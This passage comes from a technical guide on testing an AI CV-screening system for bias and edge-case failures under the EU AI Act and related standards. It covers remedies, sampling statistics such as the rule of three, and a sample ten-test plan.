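|---|---|---|
| File reading | Compare the extracted facts with the CVs | More extraction errors for one group |
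| Training data | Retrain with more examples from the group | The gap shrinks as examples are added |
| Labels | Have a panel reassess the test CVs | The gap changes with the new labels |
| Model | Neutralise one detail in the test CVs | The gap shrinks without that detail |
| Cut-off | Calculate the gap at every permitted cut-off | The gap is large in only part of the range |
| Human use | Compare the recommendations with the final decisions | The gap grows after the recommendation |

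A difference between groups can have several causes. Suppose the true positive rate is eight points lower for women, but only three points lower after the tester fills in the employment gaps on every CV. The system's treatment of employment gaps then explains about five points of the difference, and the tester still has to look for what causes the other three.

### What the remedies cost

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) covers ways to treat bias by changing the data or by changing the algorithm or its training, and gives separate guidance on pre-trained models. The European standards bodies have adopted this technical specification, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

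Raising the match threshold is quick, but it may lose more correct matches for some groups than for others. Raising the Cognitec threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all false positives and lowered the overall true positive rate from 99.0% to 91.9%. The rate fell by 1.5 percentage points for Asian people and by 12.3 for black people. Police reported a much larger drop in possible matches, but that drop does not show how many correct matches they lost, because some of the missing results would have been wrong.

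Written instructions against bias cost almost nothing, but they did not hold up in the realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models internally. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the researchers found the direction in which these lists differ between, say, black and white applicants. While the model reads a CV, their program moves its position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

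new position = old position − (distance along the direction − midpoint) × direction

The remaining gaps were usually below one point and always below 2.5. On a general knowledge exam, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points. That exam does not measure how well a model judges applicants, so the provider would have to test for any loss in hiring performance. The provider also needs access to the model's internal values, which suppliers of hosted models rarely give.

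If the cause lies in the data or labels, the provider has to pay for new CVs or expert assessments and then retrain the model. Accuracy may then appear to fall because the new model no longer copies the old recruiters' mistakes, so the provider should measure accuracy against the corrected labels.

Replacing the model can avoid the trade-off. On the same photographs, Idemia's algorithm at its best thresholds found everyone with no false matches, which Cognitec's did not achieve at any of the five settings. A provider choosing a model for a CV tool can compare models on both accuracy and bias, as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) does for several language models and a purpose-built hiring model. Because closing one gap can open another, the provider has to repeat the full set of tests on new CVs after any fix.

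### Remedies that treat groups differently

Using group data to find a better rule for everyone raises few problems under equality law. If the tests show that penalising employment gaps harms women, the provider can stop penalising gaps for all applicants. The internal edit by Karvonen and Marks also applies the same operation to every CV.

By contrast, separate cut-offs for men and women, such as 70 points for men and 66 for women, are lawful only if they qualify as positive action. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Marschall* (1997) that an employer may prefer an equally qualified woman where women are under-represented, as long as it considers each man's individual circumstances. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted guaranteed interviews for qualified women in fields where they are under-represented. But in *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred less qualified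 candidates of the under-represented sex.

The provider might argue that the tool underrates women, so that a woman's 66 represents the same ability as a man's 70. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, and a provider with enough evidence to prove the claim could usually correct the score instead. Separate cut-offs by ethnicity would also require the tool to have every applicant's ethnic origin at the time of the decision, which is hard to reconcile with the conditions in Article 4a on strict necessity and deletion.

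## Finding edge cases and estimating how often they fail

A tester looking for ways the CV tool fails should give it the strangest CVs that applicants might plausibly send, but estimating how often it fails requires a random sample of the CVs they really send. If the tester picks 200 difficult CVs and the tool mishandles 40, the provider has 40 failures to investigate but can't conclude that the tool fails one applicant in five. The provider needs the difficult CVs to meet the AI Act's duty to deal with foreseeable risks, and the random sample to test the tool against the "probabilistic thresholds" the Act requires.

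Two sets of international standards offer methods, though neither gives a presumption of conformity with the Act. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that a vehicle causes when nothing in it has broken, such as when its software misclassifies a shadow as a pedestrian. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Testers look for unknown situations that the vehicle handles unsafely, and engineers then try to make them safe.

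The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) uses mathematical methods that end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3, still a draft when it was circulated (ISO, 2025), uses statistics. Statistical tests can't give certainty, but they can explore a much wider range of inputs, so they suit a CV tool better.

### Listing hazards and operating conditions

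Testers first list the conditions the system might encounter. The draft of Part 3 recommends starting from the system's intended domain and dividing it into such conditions, as a carmaker might divide driving conditions into weather, lighting and road surface. Testers then add conditions found through real failures. For the CV tool, the list might include file types, languages, date formats, career patterns and kinds of job, with a note on what could go wrong under each and whom it would harm.

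The list should also mark where the domain ends. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Its domain includes background noise and borrowed English words, but not Austrian German. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers can still be worthwhile, because customers then know what to expect if they use it for Austrian German.

A good list of edge cases can reveal failures that don't show in the average. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined software that looked for hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist labelled the fractures in the test images by position and type. The software found 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the subtle ones. It therefore missed subtle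 fractures about five times as often as fractures overall.

The method misses conditions nobody on the team thought of. Lists also go out of date, for instance when a popular job site changes the layout of its CVs.

### Testing boundary values

Testers already check the tool's ordinary code on either side of the cut-off score. The learned model has no written limits, so they can test it with extreme applications instead, such as one with no experience, a job that lasted one day or a CV of 40 pages. They can also change one quantity in small steps, such as the length of an employment gap, and look for a sudden jump in the score. These tests find truncated text, misread units and thresholds that the model learnt by accident. They miss failures in the middle of the range and those that occur only when two unusual conditions are combined.

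In medicine, testers can take the boundaries between groups of cases from existing treatment rules. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial product on 114 cases of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. After an injury, doctors can usually observe a pocket of air up to 35 mm deep, while a deeper one may need a tube to drain it. The software found 61.0% of the pockets overall, but the rate was 97.4% for those deeper than 35 mm and 44.9% for the others.

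The only large pocket it missed measured 38 mm. This is weak evidence because it is a single case with an unusual shape, but a tester would benefit from collecting more images of pockets close to 35 mm, the size at which a miss starts to change the treatment.

### Covering combinations

Some failures appear only when conditions coincide. Four conditions with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and ten such conditions give 59,049. Pairwise testing keeps the number down by covering every combination of any two conditions at least once. For four conditions, nine tests are enough:

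| Test | File | Employment | Dates | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text PDF | One job at a time | Day, month, year | German |
| 2 | Text PDF | Overlapping jobs | Month, year | French |
| 3 | Text PDF | Long gap | Year only | Both |
| 4 | Word file | One job at a time | Month, year | Both |
| 5 | Word file | Overlapping jobs | Year only | German |
| 6 | Word file | Long gap | Day, month, year | French |
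| 7 | Scan | One job at a time | Year only | French |
| 8 | Scan | Overlapping jobs | Day, month, year | Both |
| 9 | Scan | Long gap | Month, year | German |

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 54 combinations. Each test covers six of these, so nine is also the minimum number of tests needed to cover them all.

Pairwise tests find any failure that one or two conditions can cause, but they are much weaker against failures that need three. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 combinations of three levels. For example, the table has no scanned CV with overlapping jobs and dates in years only, although that may be the hardest kind for the tool to read. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that such designs are meant for coverage and don't predict how a model will behave under untested combinations.

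### Corrupting the inputs

Testers can also take good inputs and damage them. For the CV tool, they might blur a scan, drop a page or swap the day and month in every date. They then measure either the fall in accuracy or, as in metamorphic testing, the share of outputs that change. The draft of Part 3 requires a threshold set in advance. It also requires testers to try each kind of damage separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations.

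*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) shows why the combinations matter. Wan and Wang asked four AI models 1,500 questions about photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in another five, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 40 tests in which only the photograph or only the question was damaged, and 400 in which both were. The models were small and are no longer current, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the comparison between test methods is still useful.

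| Result | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undamaged inputs | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy with one kind of damage | 69.4% | 74.3% |
| Accuracy with combined damage | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| Questions that passed undamaged and in all 40 single tests | 540 | 658 |
| Share of those that failed at least one combination | 28.7% | 25.8% |

Both models look robust by average accuracy, but more than a quarter of the questions that had passed every individual test failed at least one combined test. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average would barely register them. A provider of a CV tool that reported only the average would not know how many applicants could get a wrong score because of one bad scan.

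Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 of the 400 combinations. Pairwise designs found 53% of the vulnerable questions for one model and 57% for the other. Testing the strongest damage first found 65% and 68%, and testing in an order learnt from other models' failures found about 80% for both. Pairwise testing is a sensible start for a provider with no failure records, but a provider that has tested earlier versions of its tool should use the failures it recorded to decide what to test first.

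Testing only the worst damage can also miss failures. Among the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations, 14% and 11% still failed a milder one. A heavily mistyped question doesn't contain the same errors as a lightly mistyped one, so passing the first doesn't guarantee passing the second.

Corruption tests miss CVs that are intact but unusual, such as that of the part-time nurse and teacher. They can also report false failures, because the corruption may change the right answer or the grader may be wrong. Wan and Wang rechecked 71 of their more doubtful failures by hand and judged 57 to be real.

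### Simulation

Carmakers and robotics companies test systems in simulations, where failures don't hurt anyone. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that generates layouts with features such as narrow passages and hidden objects. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit in one of these layouts, engineers record an unknown, unsafe situation, as defined in ISO 21448, and look for a fix.

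Controlled conditions also let testers find out how much disturbance a system can tolerate. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined AI driving models under sensor noise in six scenarios. A manufacturer that applied a single noise limit to all six scenarios would have restricted the car more than necessary in four of them.

For the CV tool, a simulator can be a simple program that invents a career, adds up the years of experience and writes the matching CV. The tester then knows the correct number of years for every CV, which solves the oracle problem for that fact, and can make as many CVs as needed. However, the simulator produces only what its programmers put in, so if they assume that people hold one job at a time, it will never generate overlapping jobs. Testers should also use real CVs to confirm any failure found this way, since it may come from an oddity of the simulator.

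### Automatic search for groups with high error

Clustering, which the Dutch auditors used on DUO's student algorithm, can also find groups of cases with a high error rate. For images or CVs, the program first turns each case into a list of numbers. A person then works out what the cases in a high-error cluster have in common.

In the best-known example of why to look for edge cases, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that detected pneumothorax in chest X-rays, using a collection of 112,120 images. The model had an AUC of 0.87, which is the chance that it rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and found that many had no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which means the model was worse at finding patients who still needed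 treatment. About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

A simple clustering program largely rediscovered the problem. Drains appeared in 84% of cases in its low-error cluster and 17% in its high-error cluster. On a second collection, of bone and joint X-rays, the same program failed to separate the subtypes the radiologist had identified.

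The commercial software that Nakamura and colleagues tested shows no sign of the drain problem. A drain was present in 45% of the cases it found and 42% of those it missed. This is modest evidence, based on 114 cases from one hospital, but it suggests that the flaw isn't inevitable.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied the search on a larger scale in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, using a model to detect enlarged hearts that they trained and tested on 223,228 chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race and camera position, and from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups that the search found.

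The group with the lowest figure doesn't tell a doctor much about which patients are at risk, because the program used the model's own predictions to form the groups. The model labelled almost everyone in that group "enlarged", so it correctly classified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. A more informative group consisted disproportionately of men with a high body mass index. The model detected about 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47% overall, though with so few cases the true figure could be twice as high. The recorded data did not explain some of the groups at all.

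*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a group of skin lesion photographs, 721 of harmless lesions and 17 of malignant ones, on which a model's accuracy was 5%. The model must have raised a false alarm for nearly all the harmless lesions.

Researchers can test how much such a search misses by planting a failure and checking whether the search finds it. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted one by training models on chest X-rays that included very few side views of enlarged hearts, so the models did badly on those images. When the search could read the image records, which state the camera position, an average of 91% of its ten highest-ranked images came from the planted group, compared with 30% for a simple baseline. With the images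 alone, the figure was 62%. When the planted fault was wrong training labels, only about half the versions of the search beat the baseline.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) suggest one reason the search can miss failures. Training teaches a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant, such as image grain, so clusters built from the network's internal numbers may not show a failure that those details cause. They instead grouped images by the pattern of fine and coarse detail, and again found errors concentrated in certain clusters. This is a reason to run the search twice for the CV tool, once on the model's internal numbers and once on facts such as file size, page count and number of jobs.

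As with any long list of comparisons, some groups will look bad by chance, so the tester should confirm each one on new cases.

### Experts and red teams

A radiologist noticed the chest drains while reading through missed cases one by one. For the CV tool, a recruiter could do the same by reading a few hundred wrong scores and looking for a pattern.

A red team tries to make the system fail. The checks that Buscemi and colleagues derive from Article 15 include red-teaming and stress tests with edge cases. Red teams often play hostile attackers, but people who know unusual careers well are more useful for finding edge cases. A refugee adviser might write a CV with a degree from a university that no longer exists. A former soldier might list six postings in four countries under a single employer.

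Experts find failures that depend on knowledge of the world, which automatic methods rarely find. The results depend heavily on which experts take part, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a person reading through errors may overlook a rare but serious subtype. Expert sessions are also hard to repeat, so the provider should add every CV that caused a failure to its regression suite.

### Why hard cases cannot give a rate

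These methods all target cases where failures are likely, so the share of tests that fail depends on the tester's skill and choices as well as on the tool. A better red team would get a higher failure rate from the same tool.

To estimate a failure rate, the tester must know how likely each case was to enter the sample. The simplest method is to sample at random, so that every CV in the intended population has the same chance of being chosen. The random sample must also be separate from the CVs used to search for failures, because the developers will have fixed the failures found in those.

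### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the tool fails on a share p of all CVs, and the tester draws n of them at random. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 in 1,000 and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A tool that fails at least that often would therefore get through 3,000 CVs without a failure less than one time in 20. If the tester sees none, the result supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. To find n for any other limit, set the expression equal to 0.05:

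n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Reaching a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 CVs without a failure.

One failure changes the calculation. The tester now needs the rate at which no failures or one failure would together have a 5% chance:

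(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If one of n test cases fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.74 / n. With 3,000 CVs, that limit is about 1 in 630, compared with 1 in 1,000 if none fail.

| Failures seen | Upper limit from 3,000 cases | Cases needed to support 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
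| 1 | 1 in 630 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

The provider has to choose a row before the test. Suppose it plans for 3,000 CVs, sees one failure and then tests another 1,750 to try to qualify under the second row. A tool whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. The provider also can't fix the failure and keep the other 2,999 results, because they came from the old version.

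A zero-failure test can also reject good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A provider that expects a rate close to its limit should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

### What an overall rate hides

If one CV in 500 has overlapping jobs, a random sample of 3,000 contains about six of them. If the tool handles all six correctly, the test shows only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate on such CVs is below 39%. A tool that gets one in ten of them wrong would still have a better than even chance of handling all six correctly.

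Medicine has the same difficulty with rarer conditions, even after pooling many studies. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, estimated that research software had a sensitivity of 74.9% (confidence interval 59% to 91%) for epidural bleeds, which form just inside the skull. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a review from October 2026, estimated 89.4% (68% to 97%). The intervals overlap too much to show whether the software improved.

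### Sampling rare cases more heavily

To show that the tool misreads at most 2% of CVs with overlapping jobs, a provider needs to test 149 of them without a failure. A random sample of all applications would have to include about 74,500 to contain that many. Finding the CVs with overlaps first and drawing 149 of them at random takes far less work. The draw must still be random, because testing the 149 hardest would not show how often the tool misreads CVs with overlaps.

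The same idea can reduce the cost of an overall rate, if the tester weights the results back to the real proportions. Suppose 5% of CVs are poor scans and the tool fails on 10% of them, but on only 0.1% of the rest. The tester takes 2,000 poor scans and 4,000 other CVs, and sees 200 failures among the scans and four among the others. The raw failure rate is 3.4%, which describes nobody's applicants. The weighted rate is:

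0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.595%

The standard error is about 0.06 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 17,500 CVs to reach the same precision, so the weighted design cuts the work by about two-thirds.

The saving depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. Each failure among the other CVs counts 9.5 times as much as one among the scans, so a few unexpected failures among the other CVs would change the estimate considerably.

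In a simulator, the tester can estimate how often a rare failure occurs by working towards it in stages, a technique called multi-level splitting in the draft of Part 3. Suppose a failure means that the tool gets an applicant's total experience wrong by more than ten years. The tester runs 1,000 invented CVs, and the tool is wrong by more than one year on 100 of them. A program makes small random changes to those 100, always keeping the error above one year, until it has 1,000 new CVs. If the tool is wrong by more than three years on 100 of these, the program uses them to make another 1,000 in the same way, now keeping the error above three years. If the tool is wrong by more than ten years on 100 of this last set, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

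At best, these 3,000 results give an estimate as precise as 37,000 ordinary ones would. The gain is smaller in practice because the altered CVs resemble one another. The estimated rate is also for the simulator's applicants, and applies to real applicants only if the simulator's proportions are correct.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 test CVs come from 100 templates on job sites, and the tool fails on every CV in a template it can't read, the test has examined only 100 independent cases. Finding no failures would then support a failure rate below 3%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent CVs would support. The provider should count templates, employers and job types as well as CVs, and draw from as many of each as it can.

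They also assume that the tester notices every failure. If reviewers catch only 80% of wrong scores, 3,000 apparently clean CVs support an upper limit of 1 in 800 on the failure rate. The provider can measure the share that reviewers catch by slipping known errors into the CVs they check.

The most common problem is probably that the sample doesn't represent the applicants. The 95% confidence level doesn't account for this, because it covers only random sampling error.

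### When to stop searching

A provider can never test every possible CV. ISO 21448 addresses this problem by calling for acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the evidence must cover unknown hazardous situations as well as known ones. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says the chance of meeting further unknown and unsafe situations should be "sufficiently low", which is hard to quantify.

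Testers can use a random sample to estimate roughly how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind of failure. They sort the failures in the sample into kinds, count the kinds that appeared exactly once, and divide that count by the sample size. This is the Good–Turing estimate. If 10,000 random CVs produce nine kinds of failure, four of which appear only once, the chance is about 4 in 10,000. The estimate doesn't work for results from a deliberate search.

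A provider can decide in advance to stop searching once it has tested every listed hazard and pair of conditions, and two successive rounds by new people have found no new kind of serious failure. New people are needed because a tired team stops finding failures even when some remain. A fixed number of tests is a poor stopping rule by itself, because how much those tests find depends on their order. In Wan and Wang's experiment, the first ten combinations found about 70% of the vulnerable questions in the learnt order and about 30% in the strongest-first order.

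### The cases nobody can list

A random sample can reveal failures that nobody imagined, which may be the worst ones and which no list of edge cases will contain, because it includes unknown kinds of CV in proportion to how often they occur. It offers little protection against the rarest kinds. A kind that makes up one CV in 100,000 has a 97% chance of being absent from a sample of 3,000, but a tool with a million applicants a year would still receive about ten of them annually.

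A provider doesn't have to let the tool decide every case. It can limit the intended purpose to conditions it has tested, such as CVs in two languages and certain file types, and have the software refuse the rest. The limits can vary with the situation, as they did for noise in the six driving scenarios. Within those limits, the tool can pass uncertain cases to a person. Under the draft of Part 3, this counts as a form of robustness, and testers may then assess whether the system recognises the cases it should hand over.

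Suppose the tool fails on 500 of 100,000 CVs, and 400 of those failures are among the 5,000 CVs with the least certain scores. If the tool refers those 5,000 to a recruiter, 100 failures remain among the 95,000 it scores alone. The failure rate falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 950, provided the recruiter handles the referred CVs well.

Testers should also measure the share of failures that the tool refers, because a model can be confidently wrong. A tool that credits the nurse and teacher with twenty-four years of experience may rate the application as strong with high confidence and not refer it. Simple checks that don't rely on the model's confidence can catch some of these cases. For example, a rule could refer any CV on which the years of experience exceed the years since the applicant left school.

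Referral can also create bias. If the tool refers 3% of men and 12% of women, and referred applicants wait an extra week while the employer fills its interview slots, the safeguard puts women at a disadvantage. The provider should therefore compare referral rates and waiting times between groups, as well as recommendations.

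## A test plan for a CV-screening system

Under the draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, a test plan describes the objectives of testing and "the means and schedule for achieving them". Clause 8, which falls between the clauses on evaluating and reducing risks, has separate parts on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The criteria for acceptable risk are in clause 4, so a provider who follows the draft in order has its risk limits before it designs a test.

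The draft places the plan in the risk management file, the records that risk management produces. An inspector can then compare each tolerance with the risk it is supposed to limit. Annex IV of the AI Act also requires test procedures and reports in the technical documentation, so it makes sense to keep one copy and refer to it from both places.

Real-world testing means a temporary trial in the setting where customers will use the system, and participants may have to give informed consent. For a CV tool, the participants are applicants who want a job, so the plan below uses no live applications until the tool has passed every other test.

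The German standards body, DIN, accepted comments on the draft until 11 November 2026. A standards catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, which leaves little time to address the comments.

### What the plan contains

prEN 18228 takes its definition of a test plan from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, the international standards for software testing, so one document can serve both. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), gives a template with nine main headings.

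The table fills in the headings for the running example. All figures and dates in the plan are illustrative because neither the Act nor the draft standard gives any numbers.

| Heading | Entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Context of testing | Version 4.2, frozen on 3 May 2027, with a fixed cut-off of 70 points. It scores CVs in German or French for office, nursing and warehouse jobs in Germany and France, and recommends applicants for interview. A recruiter makes the decision. |
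| Assumptions and constraints | An expert panel's verdict counts as the truth about who is qualified. The supplier keeps the language model on one version. The provider deletes the data on origin by 31 December 2027. |
| Stakeholders | Employers, applicants, the model supplier, a disability organisation and an advice centre for migrants |
| Testing communication | The developers learn only whether a test passed, unless it fails and they have to find the cause. |
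| Risk register | A link to the risk analysis, with one entry for each test |
| Test strategy | Ten tests, each with a tolerance and an action on failure |
| Activities and estimates | Expert assessment of 28,000 CVs for the comparison of women and men, at five minutes each: about 2,300 hours |
| Staffing | A named owner for each test |
| Schedule | Data ready by 30 June 2027, tests in July, any retests in September, release in January 2028 |

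The template also has fields for an approval authority, a status and a change history. The change history deserves the most care because it can show that the provider set a tolerance before seeing a result.

Organisations may adapt the headings, and the documents can be spreadsheets or photographs of a whiteboard. A photograph may be enough to record a discussion of possible hazards, but it is a poor record of a tolerance that someone has to sign.

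### What the plan leaves out

The *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) from InfoGovANZ, an information-governance group in Australia and New Zealand, has a field for what the plan does not cover and why. The CV tool's plan excludes CVs in other languages, because the provider has no test data for them, and apprenticeships, because many applicants are under 18 and have very short CVs. It also excludes decisions about existing staff, which are outside the tool's intended purpose.

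Excluding Spanish CVs in the documentation doesn't protect applicants if the software still scores them. The tool therefore has to recognise excluded CVs and pass them to a recruiter, and the testers check that it does. The sales brochure has to stay within the same limits, because under the Act sales material helps define the intended purpose. If the provider advertises in the brochure that the tool ranks "any CV in any language", it has to test that claim.

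Some groups in scope are too small to test. Suppose the provider finds only 120 applicants who are women over 55 with a family origin outside the EU. Comparing them with 2,200 other applicants could reliably show only that the gap in selection rates is below about 14 percentage points. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that a standard might require providers to publish a list of what they have and have not yet tested, with a schedule for the rest. The plan would list this group as "not yet tested" and give a date for collecting more CVs.

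### The ten tests

| No. | Risk | Legal duty | Data | Measure | Tolerance | Sample size | Method | Owner | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool overlooks qualified people of one sex | Articles 9 and 10, Annex IV | Real CVs with the panel's verdicts | True positive rate | Gap of 5 points | 1,400 qualified women and 1,400 qualified men | Group comparison | Fairness lead | Hold release and trace the gap |
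| 2 | It overlooks qualified people of one age group | Articles 9 and 10, Annex IV | As in test 1, with extra older applicants | True positive rate | Gap of 5 points | 1,400 qualified people in each band: under 40, 40–54, 55 and over | Group comparison | Fairness lead | Hold release and remove clues to age, such as graduation years |
| 3 | It disadvantages people by origin | Articles 9 and 10, Annex IV | CVs from volunteers who state their origin | Selection rate | Gap of 5 points | 2,200 people in each of two groups | Group comparison, weighted by job | Fairness lead | Hold release and have the panel assess both groups |
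| 4 | A career break costs an applicant the interview | Article 9(2) | Copies with and without a two-year break for childcare | Recommendation rate | Gap of 2 points | 1,500 pairs | Paired inputs | Model lead | Hold release and stop penalising breaks for everyone |
| 5 | A foreign diploma counts for less than an equivalent local one | Articles 9(2) and 10 | Copies with a local or a foreign diploma of the same official level | Recommendation rate | Gap of 2 points | 1,500 pairs | Paired inputs | Model lead | Hold release and find the stage that loses the diploma |
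| 6 | An unusual name corrupts the record | Article 15(4) | Real CVs with names drawn from a list of unusual ones | Share with changed facts | 1% | 299 CVs, none wrong | Comparison of extracted facts | File-reading lead | Correct the file reader |
| 7 | The tool mixes up jobs and dates in a two-column file | Article 15(4) | Random two-column CVs | Share with a wrong date or employer | 2% | 390 CVs, at most 3 wrong | Check against a record made by hand | File-reading lead | Send two-column files to a recruiter until the tool reads them correctly |
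| 8 | It miscounts part-time jobs that overlap | Articles 9(2) and 15(4) | Random CVs with overlapping jobs | Share with experience wrong by over six months | 2% | 390 CVs, at most 3 wrong | Check against a record made by hand | File-reading lead | Send such CVs to a recruiter until the count is right |
| 9 | Illness or disability behind a gap costs an applicant the interview | Article 9(2) and (9) | Copies that explain the same gap by illness or by travel | Recommendation rate | Gap of 2 points | 1,500 pairs | Paired inputs | Fairness lead | Hold release and hide the reasons for gaps from the model |
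| 10 | The same CV gets different decisions | Articles 9(6) and 15(1) | Random CVs | Share whose recommendation changes within 20 runs | 1% | 1,000 CVs, at most 4 changing | Repeated runs | Model lead | Score each CV several times and use the middle score |

Tests 1 to 5 and test 9 are equivalence tests with a 90% confidence interval. Tests 1 and 2 also require the tool to find at least 75% of the qualified people in every group, to prevent levelling down. The other tests use the failure limits derived from the zero-failure rule and its extensions. An application referred to a recruiter counts as not recommended, so the tool can't pass by referring everyone with a foreign diploma.

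Test 3 uses selection rates because the provider would struggle to find 1,400 qualified volunteers of each origin. A gap in these rates may come from real differences between the applicants, so the panel has to assess both groups if the test fails. A failed test still delays the release. The two groups are also coarse, and putting everyone with a family origin outside the EU into one group could hide a problem that affects only people with Turkish names.

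The CV copies in the paired tests must be matched carefully. In test 4, the copy with the career break starts its first job two years earlier, so that both copies show the same experience. This makes the applicant look about two years older, which testers must consider when interpreting a small difference between the results. Test 9 can show that the tool reacts to illness, but it would miss a tool that penalises all career breaks equally, which test 4 should catch. Test 9 uses invented illness details, so it needs no real health data.

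prEN 18228 supports the inclusion of tests 4, 5 and 9. According to the draft, people can belong to a vulnerable group temporarily, for example after a change in health, a job loss or migration. A provider who looks only for permanent characteristics could overlook a nurse returning to work after cancer treatment.

All ten tests examine the finished tool. Buscemi and colleagues sort checks by whether they concern data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product, which helps to show quickly what a plan lacks. The table has no checks on data, so the plan requires them before July. The testers compare the test CVs with those of recent applicants and measure how often panel members disagree. They record the results in a test data readiness report, another of the ISO/IEC/IEEE templates.

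Punzi and colleagues offer a much longer check for recruitment tools, with 94 requirements and 488 guiding questions. They ask, for example, how the provider chose its labels and whether the people who assigned them had varied perspectives. Their questions still refer to Article 10(5) on sensitive data, which Article 4a has replaced.

The plan requires two complete, sealed sets of test data, A and B, so the provider can repeat all ten tests on new CVs after a correction. A provider that budgets for only one set will be tempted to reuse it for the retest.

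### Why five points for women and men

The owner of test 1 has to explain what the tolerance means for applicants. The provider expects 200,000 applications a year, half of them from women, and one woman in five is qualified. With a five-point gap, about 1,000 qualified women a year would miss out on a recommendation, and most would never learn why. Under prEN 18228, interference with a fundamental right counts as harm even if the person is unaware of it.

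A thousand people is too many to treat as a normal result. The provider must rule out a gap of five points, and the pass rule is stricter than that limit. Even a tool with a true gap of four points would pass only about one time in six.

The provider also has to show that no better tool was available. On the validation data, the most accurate versions had gaps of one to four points, and the provider chose the one with the smallest gap. The panel found that the recruiters whose decisions trained the model had a gap of nine points. The provider records this figure in the plan but doesn't rely on it, because a tool can be less biased than those recruiters and still be unfair.

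A tolerance of three points would protect women better, but the panel would have to assess about 38,500 CVs for each data set instead of 14,000. This extra work is the weakest part of the justification for a wider tolerance, because the draft standard defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", which do not include a provider's budget. The provider therefore commits in the plan to a limit of three points for the next major version, which gives it time to collect more CVs. An authority might still say that three points should apply from the start.

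### Why 2% for overlapping jobs

If one CV in 500 has overlapping jobs, the tool's customers receive about 400 such CVs a year. An error rate of 2% would affect about eight people a year. Most of them could be women, who work part-time more often than men, so the testers also report errors by sex.

A low limit is reasonable because an applicant's total experience, unlike a score, has a right answer. A limit of 10% would be hard to defend for a sum that a recruiter can do on paper. But no sample could prove an error rate of zero, and some scans are so poor that even a careful person would misread the dates.

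A limit of 1% is not feasible for now because there are too few suitable CVs. Data sets A and B need 390 CVs each, which uses nearly all the suitable ones from two years of applications. Halving the limit to 1% would require roughly four years of applications, and the oldest CVs would poorly represent current applicants.

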